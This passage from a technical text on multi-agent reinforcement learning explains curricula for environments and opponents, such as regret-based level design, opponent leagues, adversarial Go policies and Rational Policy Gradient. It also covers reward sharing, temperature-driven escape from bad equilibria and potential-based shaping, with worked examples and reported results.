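A random designer uses each level a third of the time. A designer that minimizes the agent's return picks the level with the walled-off goal, where the agent can learn nothing. A designer that maximizes regret picks the maze. Once the agent earns 7.5 in the maze, regret there falls to 0.5, and the open room becomes the better choice until the designer finds a harder level.

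The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) estimated it with a second learning agent in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their method, PAIRED, a designer network builds a level and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average. The designer and the second agent learn to increase this estimate, while the first agent learns to reduce it. An impossible level gives both agents the same return, so the designer gets no reward for building one.

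If all three networks reach an equilibrium, the first agent's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that such an agent succeeds on every solvable level if a single policy could do so and the rewards for success and failure are clearly separate. But training may not reach that equilibrium, and the estimated regret can be too low or too high. If the second agent's best return in the maze is 3, the estimate is 1 instead of 6, and the designer gets no more reward for the maze than for the open room. If two equally good agents each get returns of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on a level that depends on luck, the best is 8 and the average is 2, so the estimate is again 6.

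Later methods mostly drop the second agent. They generate levels at random, store the ones with the highest estimated regret and train on those repeatedly. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common estimate called positive value loss, which averages how far results exceed the critic's predictions and ignores results that fall short. An agent that has never come close to solving a hard level may never exceed the predictions there, so this estimate can miss the levels the agent most needs to practise. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues conclude in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. Their replacement is based on results that fall short of predictions, and it gave better results.

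*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler measure called learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. If p is the chance of success, a standard formula is p(1 − p), which is zero for both impossible and mastered levels and highest at p = 1/2. Learnability suits single-agent and cooperative tasks better than competitive ones. Two equal opponents each win half the time on any symmetrical level, so in self-play all such levels would get the same score.

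With several agents, regret also depends on who else is playing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as

regret = V(π*, π₋ᵢ, θ) − V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, θ)

where V is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, show why a designer should choose the level and the opponent together. In their example with three opponents and four levels, choosing the opponent and the level with the highest average regret gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, but another pair has a regret of 0.6.

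In self-play, stored regret estimates become unreliable because the opponent keeps changing after the designer measures the regret. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore save frozen copies of the agent as opponents and keep a separate list of difficult levels for each. They tested the method in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, on levels designed by people and against unfamiliar opponents. It beat six combinations of simpler ways to choose levels and opponents, as well as specialists trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. The tests don't measure how well the agents would do against an opponent trained specifically to exploit them.

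Their theory covers two-player zero-sum games. It predicts that if training reaches equilibrium and the players can see everything, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy on every level the designer still uses. If some settings are hidden, the agent compromises across the levels it can't tell apart, and its policy may not be the best one for the level the operator cares about.

In cooperative games, however, a pair with a private convention can get the best possible return on every level, so its regret is zero and gives the designer no sign of a problem. Measuring regret with partners from other runs would reveal the convention, but Lauffer and colleagues warn that if the designer can also train those partners, it may train them to sabotage the game.

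### Starting in the middle of a game

When every episode starts the same way, agents rarely practise positions they can only reach by playing well. Suppose an important decision comes after 200 steps, and at each step the agents have a 1% chance of making a mistake that ends the episode. They will reach the decision in only 13% of episodes, compared with 90% if episodes start ten steps before it.

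An operator can generate such positions at random, save them from earlier games or take them from recordings, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. Sisask and colleagues generate theirs by picking a 200-metre square of Tartu and placing 32 vehicles in it at least 15 metres apart, most of them already moving slowly along a lane. They turn all the traffic lights off in half the episodes and start each light in a random state in the rest. An episode lasts only 20 to 40 seconds, so they add the critic's estimate of future reward at the end. Otherwise, drivers would learn to act as if nothing after the cut-off mattered.

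Varied starts could also help agents escape a low-payoff equilibrium. If some episodes of Monster-Hunt began with both agents on the same square next to the monster, the agents would catch it together far more often and could learn to chase it. As with reward randomization, this works only if the agents keep cooperating when episodes begin from the ordinary start.

This procedure changes the original game less than new rewards do. If the agents can see the whole position, the best action in that position doesn't depend on how the episode began. Policies that are in equilibrium from every position are therefore also in equilibrium from the original game's usual start.

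Hidden information weakens that argument. In poker, players can infer something about an opponent's cards from a raise. If a program generates a random mid-game position that includes a raise, the raise is unrelated to the cards, and the agents may learn to ignore raises. An agent dropped into the fifth round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma needs to know who defected earlier. In such games, the operator should save positions from real play together with their history, and replace them as the agents' strategies change.

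### Unsolvable levels and forgotten conditions

A random generator, like a hostile designer, can produce impossible levels. If each of the four kinds of object in Overcooked had an 80% chance of landing within reach, only 41% of kitchens would be solvable. Jha and colleagues designed their generator to produce only solvable kitchens, and they criticize an earlier Overcooked study for allowing impossible ones. When a generator can't guarantee solvable levels, the operator can check them with a script. Discarding every level the agents have failed so far is riskier, because it also removes hard levels they could still learn from.

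Agents can also get worse in ordinary conditions while they practise unusual ones. Suppose the original environment makes up 1% of episodes, and a policy change lowers the return by 10 points there but raises it by 0.2 everywhere else. The average return rises by about 0.1, so training reinforces the change. If the original environment made up 20% of episodes, the same change would lower the average by about 1.8. Regret-based methods carry a similar risk because they stop using a level once the agent has mastered it. Samvelyan and colleagues' method partly guards against this by also considering how long ago it last measured each level. Reserving a fixed share of episodes for the original environment is a simpler safeguard.

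The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from the opposite case, in which Jha and colleagues took agents trained on varied kitchens and gave them another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, about 3% of their original training. The agents got better in that kitchen but worse in new ones, where they averaged 41.73. Even the agents trained with partly random partners, which had done badly in the original kitchens, scored 58.13 in the new ones. An operator whose environment will never change can accept this loss. Otherwise, final training on the original environment should still include varied ones and should stop when scores on unseen environments begin to fall.

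## Varying the opponents and partners

Agents can forget old opponents just as they forget old environments. A drone that learns to dodge one style of pursuit may lose the skill once its pursuers change tactics, because dodging that way no longer increases its reward. An operator can counter this by choosing which opponents the agent meets in each episode. The agent's reward function stays the same, so its behaviour is easier to predict than under random reward weights. What it learns still depends on the mixture of opponents.

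### From the latest copy to a league

The simplest scheme pairs the agent with the latest copy of itself in every game. It needs no stored policies, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. But the agent practises against only one strategy at a time, which leads to cycling in games like rock-paper-scissors.

In fictitious self-play, the operator regularly saves frozen copies of the policy and draws one uniformly at random as the opponent in each game. Suppose the saved copies of a rock-paper-scissors player choose rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game against this mixture, so the agent learns to play paper. Its new copies then raise the share of paper in the pool until scissors becomes the best reply. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the policies converges to an equilibrium under an idealized version of this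 process. The latest policy may still favour a single move, so an operator relying on that guarantee should deploy a random mixture of the saved policies.

Saving copies takes few resources, but drawing opponents uniformly from them wastes games. If the agent already beats 90 of its 100 saved opponents every time, nine games in ten teach it almost nothing. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore favour harder opponents, drawing each with a probability proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the agent's success rate against that opponent. The table shows the resulting probabilities for a pool of three opponents, next to those from an alternative weight, x(1 − x), the learnability formula used to choose environments.

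| Win rate against the opponent | (1 − x)² | Share of draws | x(1 − x) | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The first weight concentrates training on the hardest opponent, even if the agent can never beat it. The second concentrates training on evenly matched opponents, so it is safer if some opponents in the pool are far too strong.

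Both weights fall to zero for an opponent the agent always beats, so the agent never meets that opponent again, and the recorded win rate stays at 100% even if the agent has forgotten how to win. Gavin and Bronz guard against this by testing the agent on the whole pool before they save a new copy. The win-rate estimates also need enough games to be reliable. With 20 games per opponent, the estimate of a true 50% win rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

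In their simulation, three drones carrying nets chase a fourth, which tries to escape for ten seconds. Each side plays half its training games against the other side's latest policy and half against policies sampled by weight from its saved ones. Gavin and Bronz compared the resulting pursuers with two other teams, one trained only against the latest evader and one only against a scripted evader. The table gives the share of 10,000 episodes in which each team caught the evader.

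| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained on latest copies | Evader trained on weighted draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest copy | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest copy and weighted draws | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The last column favours the bottom team, which trained against earlier versions of that evader. But that team also did best in the other two columns, and caught the scripted evader more often than the team trained only against it. No team trained against uniformly drawn opponents, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of keeping old opponents from the benefit of weighting them. The scheme needs little compute, since training both sides for 5 billion steps each took about five and a half hours on one GPU.

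The scheme that takes the most compute also trains agents solely to find weaknesses in others. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind used such a league in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which reached the top human rank in the strategy video game StarCraft II. Its main agents played one another and a weighted sample of saved policies. One group of exploiters trained only against the current main agents, and a second group trained against the whole league. Periodically, an exploiter's policy joined the saved policies, and the exploiter restarted from its initial policy so that it could find a different weakness. Only three of the league's twelve learners were main agents, so most of the training went into exploiters, which were not meant to be deployed.

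Even a league contains only strategies that the learning algorithm can find. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) instead has a language model write the opponents as programs. For a chase game called Car Tag, the model reads competing programs and the result of their match, then writes a new one. If the new program uses a new kind of strategy, it is added to an archive. Otherwise, it replaces the most similar program in the archive only if it plays better. The best programs outperformed strong human-designed strategies. The approach is most attractive when an expert could describe a good strategy in words but a neural network is unlikely to discover it through training.

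### Opponents that win too often

A learner needs opponents it can sometimes beat. If it gets −1 for losing and loses every game, its baseline settles at −1. The difference between result and baseline is then always 0, so the updates contain no information about which actions were better. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs call this disengagement.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, proposed a remedy in 2003, which was to stop rewarding opponents for winning as heavily as possible. Let x be an opponent's number of wins divided by that of the best opponent in its generation. Its reward is

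f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

which is highest when x = λ. The operator chooses λ between 0.5 and 1.

| x | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

When λ is 0.75, an opponent that wins every game gets no more reward than one that wins half as many. The opponents with the highest reward lose some games, and those losses show which learners are better than the rest.

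Cartlidge and Bullock tested the formula on two populations of 25 strings, each made of 100 zeros and ones. In a contest, the string with more ones wins. They gave the opponents an advantage by making 75% of their mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for the learners. With λ at 1, the opponents sometimes got so far ahead that every contest ended the same way. Selection then couldn't favor any string over another, and both populations drifted back to the level that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the opponents and 50 for the learners. In one run this lasted for 250 generations. Repeating that run with the same random seed, but lowering λ to 0.75 just before the collapse, prevented it. With λ at 0.75 from the start, contests kept producing mixed results, and both populations ended up with more ones than either would have reached alone.

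Opponents can also be too mild. At lower values of λ, the populations tended to stay engaged but stagnate well short of the best solution. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, argues that the right λ depends on the opponents' advantage and should be low when that advantage is large. The right value can also change during a run, so Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization*, adjust λ automatically. Their version was more efficient than the original on two harder problems, designing sorting networks and navigating mazes.

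The formula is better at preventing disengagement than reversing it, because once every opponent wins every contest, they all have x = 1 and get the same reward whatever λ is. It also trains opponents to lose some games on purpose, so an operator should use it only on the side that won't be deployed. In reinforcement learning, sampling opponents with weight x(1 − x) has a similar effect without changing any rewards, provided the pool contains some opponents the learner can beat.

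### Three schedules on a wind farm

Researchers haven't settled whether a bigger pool of opponents produces a more robust agent. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three opponent schedules on a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The front turbine leaves a wake of slower air, and a controller can turn that turbine slightly so that the wake misses the one behind. An adversary falsifies the controller's readings of the wind, the turbines' angles and their power output, within fixed limits, and gains whatever the controller loses.

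In the first schedule, called an arms race, each new controller trains only against the newest adversary, which trained against the previous controller. In the second, each controller trains against opponents drawn uniformly from all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise. In the third, one controller and one adversary learn at the same time.

The most robust controller came from the arms race. Under the worst attack in the final comparison, it still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained only on random noise produced 39% less. One adversary disrupted that controller partly by making the rear turbine's output read zero, and the controller responded by commanding angles that would probably have broken a real machine.

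Training against adversaries also made controllers worse when the sensors were accurate. In the arms race, performance with accurate sensors fell for several rounds, recovered, and then fell again. By round six the controller could effectively no longer handle ordinary noise, and by round nine it could no longer handle accurate readings. Controllers trained on the uniform draw did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round, but they too lost this ability after round eight. Reserving some episodes for the original conditions is a sensible safeguard here too. Keeping a copy of the controller from every round is sensible either way, because the last one may be among the worst.

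The ranking of the three schedules is weak evidence. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary a great deal between training seeds and that other seeds would almost certainly give different results. The third schedule also ran one simulation at a time, while the others ran six. The 7.9% is the worst result only among the adversaries in the comparison. A fresh adversary trained against the winning controller might well have done more damage, since new adversaries consistently beat the controllers they faced throughout the arms race.

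### Language models and fixed opponents

A single fixed expert is simpler than any pool of opponents. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on noughts and crosses, one by self-play and the other against a fixed expert. They then scored both copies in six games. The table gives normalized scores, with the model moving first in the competitive games.

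| Game | Self-play | Fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (trained on) | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 | 20.4 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Leduc poker | 58.4 | 47.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training with the fixed expert led to better play in the game itself, at least against strong computer opponents, but worse results on everything else in the table. The pattern was less consistent when the model moved second. In that position, the model trained with the fixed expert did better in both poker games (28.8 versus 3.4 in Kuhn poker).

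A second pair of models trained on Kuhn poker, one against a fixed opponent and one through self-play. Training against the fixed opponent gave no advantage even in Kuhn poker, where that model scored 76.2 when moving first, compared with 79.0 for the self-play model. It also scored exactly zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto one strategy. Zeros in all five games, including the cooperative ones, could also mean that the model had stopped producing legal moves, which the operator could check by reading its outputs. Either way, a fixed opponent may be enough for an agent that will only play one game against one kind of player, but it is a poor way to teach anything more general.

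### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Self-play can produce an agent that beats every human professional and still has a weakness that a bad player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. When planning ahead, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

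An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game, so Wang and colleagues first had to avoid disengagement. They began by training it against an early version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more moves ahead.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule blocked the trick and left KataGo about as strong as before.

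They then repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when that program did not search. It won 95.7% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when the original KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

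Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so rock-paper-scissors cycles exist even at superhuman strength. KataGo had little practice against the adversary's style from self-play, presumably because a copy of KataGo would never play so badly.

Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo specifically to resist the attack did not remove the weakness either. In 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including a different type of network and repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. An operator who adds a known exploit to the opponent pool should therefore train a new exploiter afterwards, and plan for several rounds. The second Go adversary took up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, so a serious search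 can take far more than finding the first exploit did.

### Partners who want different things

In games that mix cooperation and conflict, training with a varied pool of opponents and partners can teach an agent to recognize whom it is playing with. Baker used old policies for this purpose in the experiments on reciprocity. Tang and colleagues get their pool from reward randomization, which produces many trained pairs besides the winner. They pick at least one policy for each kind of behaviour, then train a new agent in the original game with a partner drawn at random from these policies in each episode.

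The new agent has a memory but receives no label identifying its partner, so it has to work out how to respond from the partner's moves. The critic does receive the label, which makes its predictions much easier to learn. The method can't help in a single-move game, because the agent has to act before it has seen its partner move.

In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues trained the agent with four partners and tested it with four others that behaved in similar ways. With a partner that tried to hunt with it, the agent averaged 20.9 joint catches per episode and met the monster alone only 0.4 times. With a partner that only ate apples, it mostly ate apples too. The results were much less stable with partners that chased the monster without trying to coordinate. The agent averaged 16.3 joint catches with one of them, but the standard deviation was 19.2 over three seeds, so it probably learned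 to catch the monster with this partner in at least one training run and failed to in another.

They also tested adaptation in Agar.io by replacing the partner halfway through an episode. When a competitive partner replaced a cooperative one, the agent earned 0.7 in the second half, close to the 0.8 of an agent that always competes and well above the −0.2 of one that always cooperates. After the opposite switch, it earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the agent that always cooperates. It seems to have been quicker to stop cooperating than to start. The new partners had the same general styles as the training partners, so the test doesn't show how the agent would respond to an unfamiliar style.

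### Why adversaries sabotage cooperative games

Hard opponents are useful in chess because an opponent that wins has found a real mistake. In a cooperative game, a partner can make the team fail by refusing to do its part. Weighted draws, which pick a partner more often when the agent scores badly with it, already have this problem. If the pool contains an untrained partner, the agent draws it often and learns nothing from it. An operator can instead weight each partner by the gap between its score with its own training partner and its score with the agent. An untrained partner scores zero with everyone, so its gap is zero.

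An adversary that learns to lower the agent's reward makes the problem worse, as the earlier example from Lauffer and colleagues showed. That example is equivalent to the symbol-matching game with one extra action for the partner. Both players receive the same payoff, shown in the table.

| | Partner sends 0 | Partner sends 1 | Partner sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent sends 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

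Lauffer and colleagues restrict the adversary to best responses to some possible partner, which leaves it only 0 and 1 to send. If the agent always sends 0, the adversary can still send 1, because that is the best response to a partner who sends 1. The agent then learns to send 1 more often. Training can settle only when the agent sends each symbol half the time, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with any rational partner. Two agents who share a convention would get a reward of 1.

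Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the restriction by splitting the adversary in two. (It shares its initials with Tang and colleagues' method but is unrelated.) A base agent plays a separate copy of the game with a partner called a manipulator, and learns only to maximize its own reward there. The manipulator has the hostile objective, and can pursue it only by influencing what the base agent learns. If θ stands for the base agent's parameters and μ for the manipulator's, each round has two main steps:

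1. Work out where the base agent's learning would take it: θ′ = θ + α∇U(θ, μ), where U is the base agent's reward with the manipulator.
2. Change μ in the direction that makes θ′ do worse with the agent under test.

The base agent then takes a learning step with the updated manipulator. In the symbol game, the manipulator would send 1, the base agent would learn to match it, and the agent under test would meet a partner that sends 1 for a good reason. The operator discards the manipulators after training.

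The base agent also plays a small share of its games, usually 5% to 20%, with the partners it will meet in the test. Without these games, the manipulator could win by leaving the base agent so unprepared for those partners that it behaves erratically. If the share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

Lauffer and colleagues tested Rational Policy Gradient on Overcooked. They began with adversarial diversity, which trains several pairs of cooks to score well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's, in the hope of finding different strategies. In a small kitchen, the original technique produced pairs that scored 240 together and 1.25 with partners from other pairs. The second score was low because the cooks stood in front of the plates to block anyone they didn't recognize, not because they had learned different ways to cook. With Rational Policy Gradient, the pairs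 scored 240 both with their own partners and with others, which suggests that this kitchen has hardly any incompatible strategies.

In two larger kitchens with several workable strategies, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored very poorly with partners from other training runs, while agents trained with the new method did much better. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, the new agents played almost perfectly with any partner when they were the cook who received the ingredients.

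The method can also search for faults in a finished agent. One cook trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner that the search found. The cook's strategy relied on both players circling the kitchen clockwise, and this partner went anticlockwise. Going anticlockwise is sensible, so a human partner could easily expose this fault.

Scoring well against one attack doesn't prove that an agent is robust. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.96 against one rational attack but 0.16 against a second, which searched for partners that a different agent could work with but this one couldn't. Agents trained with a rational version of PAIRED, the regret-based method used earlier for designing environments, scored 0.85 and 0.84 against the same two attacks.

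Rational Policy Gradient is not guaranteed to converge to rational behaviour, and its gradient estimates are noisy enough to need large batches. In these experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play, and adding the manipulators tripled that to about six times as long. An operator whose simulator already needs a lot of compute may find this slowdown easier to justify for one search on the finished agent than for the whole of training.

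## Changing the reward for a time and then restoring it

Searching over many reward weightings takes many training runs. An operator limited to one run can change the reward during it, wait for the agents to learn the better behaviour, and then restore the original reward. This works only in games with several equilibria, where the agents have a reason to stay at the good one after the change ends. The operator has to decide how large the change should be and how quickly to remove it.

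### Sharing the partner's reward

In the stag hunt, the operator can give each hunter part of its partner's payoff. Let w run from 0, where each hunter counts only its own payoff, to 1, where it counts both equally:

training reward = (1 − w/2) × own payoff + (w/2) × partner's payoff

Sharing makes no difference when both hunters do the same thing, because their payoffs are then equal. When one hunts stag alone, it gets −10 and its partner gets 3, so their training rewards become 6.5w − 10 and 3 − 6.5w. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the two choices yield:

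- stag: 4q + (6.5w − 10)(1 − q)
- hare: (3 − 6.5w)q + (1 − q)

Stag is better when q is above the threshold (11 − 6.5w)/12. The last column below shows how many random starts lead to stag, calculated as before.

| w | Threshold for hunting stag | Random starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.781 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.646 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.510 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 72% |

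Full sharing leads most new runs to stag, but it doesn't change a run that has already settled on hare. If neither hunter ever hunts stag, q is 0, which is below the lowest threshold. A hunter who tried stag alone would get −3.5 instead of 1. The operator should therefore start sharing at the beginning of training, or find another way to get the hunters to try stag.

### How quickly sharing can end

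As w falls, the threshold rises, and the hunters' policies have to stay above it. Suppose both hunt stag with probability p, and each update changes p by a step size η times the slope of the expected reward. If g is the gap between p and the threshold, the slope is 12g, so each update raises p by 12ηg. Lowering w by r per update raises the threshold by 6.5r/12. The gap will not shrink as long as

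12ηg ≥ 6.5r/12, or r ≤ 22ηg (approximately)

With η = 0.01 and p = 0.5, full sharing gives a gap of 0.125, so w can fall by at most 0.028 per update, and lowering it from 1 to 0 takes at least 36 updates. If the operator does this in 30 updates, the threshold rises above p about halfway through and the hunters go back to hunting hare. If the hunters have different probabilities, the same rule applies to their average.

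Waiting and then removing all the sharing at once is faster than reducing it gradually. With w held at 1, p passes 11/12 after about 13 updates, and from then on stag is the better choice even under the original payoffs. But in most real games nobody can calculate this threshold, and an operator who lowers w slowly can raise it again when cooperation starts to weaken.

A constant rate can still be unsafe, because neural networks usually compute probabilities with a softmax function, which changes slowly near 0 and 1. For a simple two-action policy, this multiplies each change in p by [p(1 − p)]². That factor is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0023 at p = 0.95, so a rate that is safe early on may be too fast later. The operator can avoid this by tying w to the measured behaviour. To keep p above the threshold by a margin m, w must be at least

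(11 − 12(p − m))/6.5

If the hunters choose stag 70% of the time and the margin is 0.05, w should stay at or above 0.49.

Random exploration can make it impossible to restore the original reward fully without losing cooperation. An agent that picks a random action 20% of the time hunts stag at most 90% of the time, which is below the 91.7% threshold under the original reward. Cooperation will then collapse before w reaches 0, however slowly the operator lowers w, so the operator has to reduce exploration first.

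In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't matter how fast w changes. Whatever the partner does, cooperation is the better choice when w is above 2/3 and defection is better when it is below. A population therefore changes its behaviour around the same w whether the operator is raising or lowering it. But in the stag hunt, hunters who learned to hunt stag at w = 1 still do so at w = 0, and hunters who learned to hunt hare at w = 0 still do so at w = 1. An operator who is unsure which kind of game the agents are playing can raise and lower w once and see whether their behaviour depends on the direction.

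### Making the bad equilibrium disappear

When a system's behaviour depends on its past settings as well as its current ones, it shows hysteresis. Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, use this to move a population out of a bad equilibrium without favouring either option. In their model, people choose between an old, wasteful technology and a better new one, and each technology is worth more when more people use it. If a share x uses the old one, the payoffs are:

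- old technology: Vx − cost
- new technology: V(1 − x)

Suppose V is 2 and the cost is 0.5. Everyone gets 1.5 if they all use the old technology and 2 if they all use the new one. But the old technology is the better choice whenever more than 62.5% of people use it, and if everyone uses it, a person who switches alone drops from 1.5 to 0.

The learners also explore, by an amount that depends on a temperature T. In reinforcement learning, T corresponds to the size of the entropy bonus. At T = 0 the learners care only about payoffs, and at a very high T they choose almost at random. The population can settle only at values of x where

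T = (4x − 2.5)/ln(x/(1 − x))

For low temperatures this equation has three solutions. Two are stable, and the third is a tipping point between them.

| Temperature | Old technology's share at the bad equilibrium | Tipping point | Old technology's share at the good equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 99.3% | 68% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 79% | 0.7% |
| 0.519 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
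| 0.53 | none | none | 1.0% |

As the temperature rises, a few people try the new technology, and fewer of them are needed to make the rest switch. At the critical temperature of 0.519, the bad equilibrium meets the tipping point. Just above that temperature, both vanish, and the old technology's share falls from about 85% to about 1%. The operator can then return the temperature to 0, and everyone ends up using the new technology. In the case that Leonardos and colleagues plot, the old technology's share falls from 69% to 15% when the bad equilibrium vanishes, and then to 0.

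They prove that this works for any starting point at which the population would otherwise stay with the old technology. The temperature can rise and fall gradually or in single jumps, as long as the population has time to settle after each change. The critical temperature is lower when the old technology costs more. The result also holds if bounded disturbances affect the learning, or if the benefit of having other users grows faster than in this example.

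Halving every reward has the same effect on where learning settles as doubling the temperature. An operator could therefore scale down all the rewards for a time instead of raising the entropy bonus. This will not work if the training program rescales rewards to a standard size, which cancels the change.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) analyses two players with separate temperatures. In one of its games, both players earn something only when they choose the same option. Player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 2 if both choose the first option, and they get 5 and 4 if both choose the second. At temperatures of 1 and 2, the players can get stuck at the second option, with player 1 choosing the first only 5% of the time. Raising player 1's temperature to 5 and then returning it to 1 leaves player 1 choosing the first option 99.7% of the time. Player 2, whose temperature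 stays at 2, chooses it about 73% of the time. The average combined payoff rises from about 7.4 to 8.7, but player 2's own payoff falls from about 3.3 to 1.5.

Both papers study idealised learners with two options, and Leonardos and colleagues leave experimental tests to future work. In a larger game, an operator would have to find the critical temperature by trial and error. A high temperature could also make agents forget useful skills, so it is sensible to save a copy of the policies before raising it.

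### Why noise alone leads to hare

In the technology example, the better option is also the less risky one, since the new technology earns more when the rest of the population chooses at random. In the stag hunt, hare is less risky, so if a high temperature makes both hunters choose almost at random, they will learn to take hare as the temperature falls again.

Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it excludes games where the best equilibrium is the riskier one for both players. They show that changing temperatures cannot return a population to such an equilibrium once it has left. A hunter who switches from stag to hare while the other keeps hunting stag loses 1, but a hunter who switches from hare to stag while the other keeps hunting hare loses 11, so the hare equilibrium withstands much more noise.

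Raising the temperature can destroy existing cooperation. With the original payoffs, the stag equilibrium disappears at a temperature of about 0.196. An entropy coefficient of 0.2 was within the range that worked best in the zero-sum games described earlier, but it would be too high here unless the program rescales the rewards.

The relative rewards therefore have to change first. When w is above 10/13, or about 0.77, the stag threshold is below 1/2, so a hunter with a random partner does better by hunting stag. Noise then favours the good equilibrium. At w = 1, taking hare instead of stag earns 12x − 7.5, where x is the probability that the partner takes hare. This is exactly three times the difference in the technology example, so the critical temperature is also three times as high, at about 1.56. Combining both changes gives a way to rescue a pair that has already settled on hare:

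1. Set w to 1.
2. Raise the temperature above 1.56, and wait for the share of hare to fall from about 85% to about 1%.
3. Lower the temperature well below 0.196 while keeping w at 1.
4. Return w to 0.

The order of the last two steps matters. If the operator restores the original payoffs while the temperature is still high, the only remaining equilibrium is close to hare, and the hunters return to it.

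### Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Sharing rewards changes which outcomes are equilibria, so the operator has to remove it and hope that the good behaviour survives. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding rewards that can guide exploration without changing the set of equilibria. The designer gives each state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem promising. When the game moves from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

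F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait for them.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. The shaping adds a state's potential to an agent's reward when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the total added over a whole game is minus the potential of the first state. With the other agents' policies fixed, this changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best responses, and therefore the equilibria, stay the same.

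Their experiment shows how the sums work out. Player 1 first chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a room where both players must pick the same action. Matching earns 10 and failing to match costs 10. The helpful potential was 5 for the start, 10 for the room, 15 for a match and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 after the game ends, the extra rewards are:

| Outcome | Extra rewards in order | Total |
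|---|---|---|
| The players match | +5, +5, −15 | −5 |
| They fail to match | +5, −10, 0 | −5 |
| Player 1 takes the safe route | −5, 0, 0 | −5 |

The extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the outcome, but they reward player 1 for entering the room even before the players have learned to match. Over 100 runs of each version, players reached the best equilibrium 72% of the time without shaping, every time with the helpful potential, and never with a misleading potential that gave the failed match the highest value. Players with the misleading potential still settled on an equilibrium, the safe route, rather than on failing to match.

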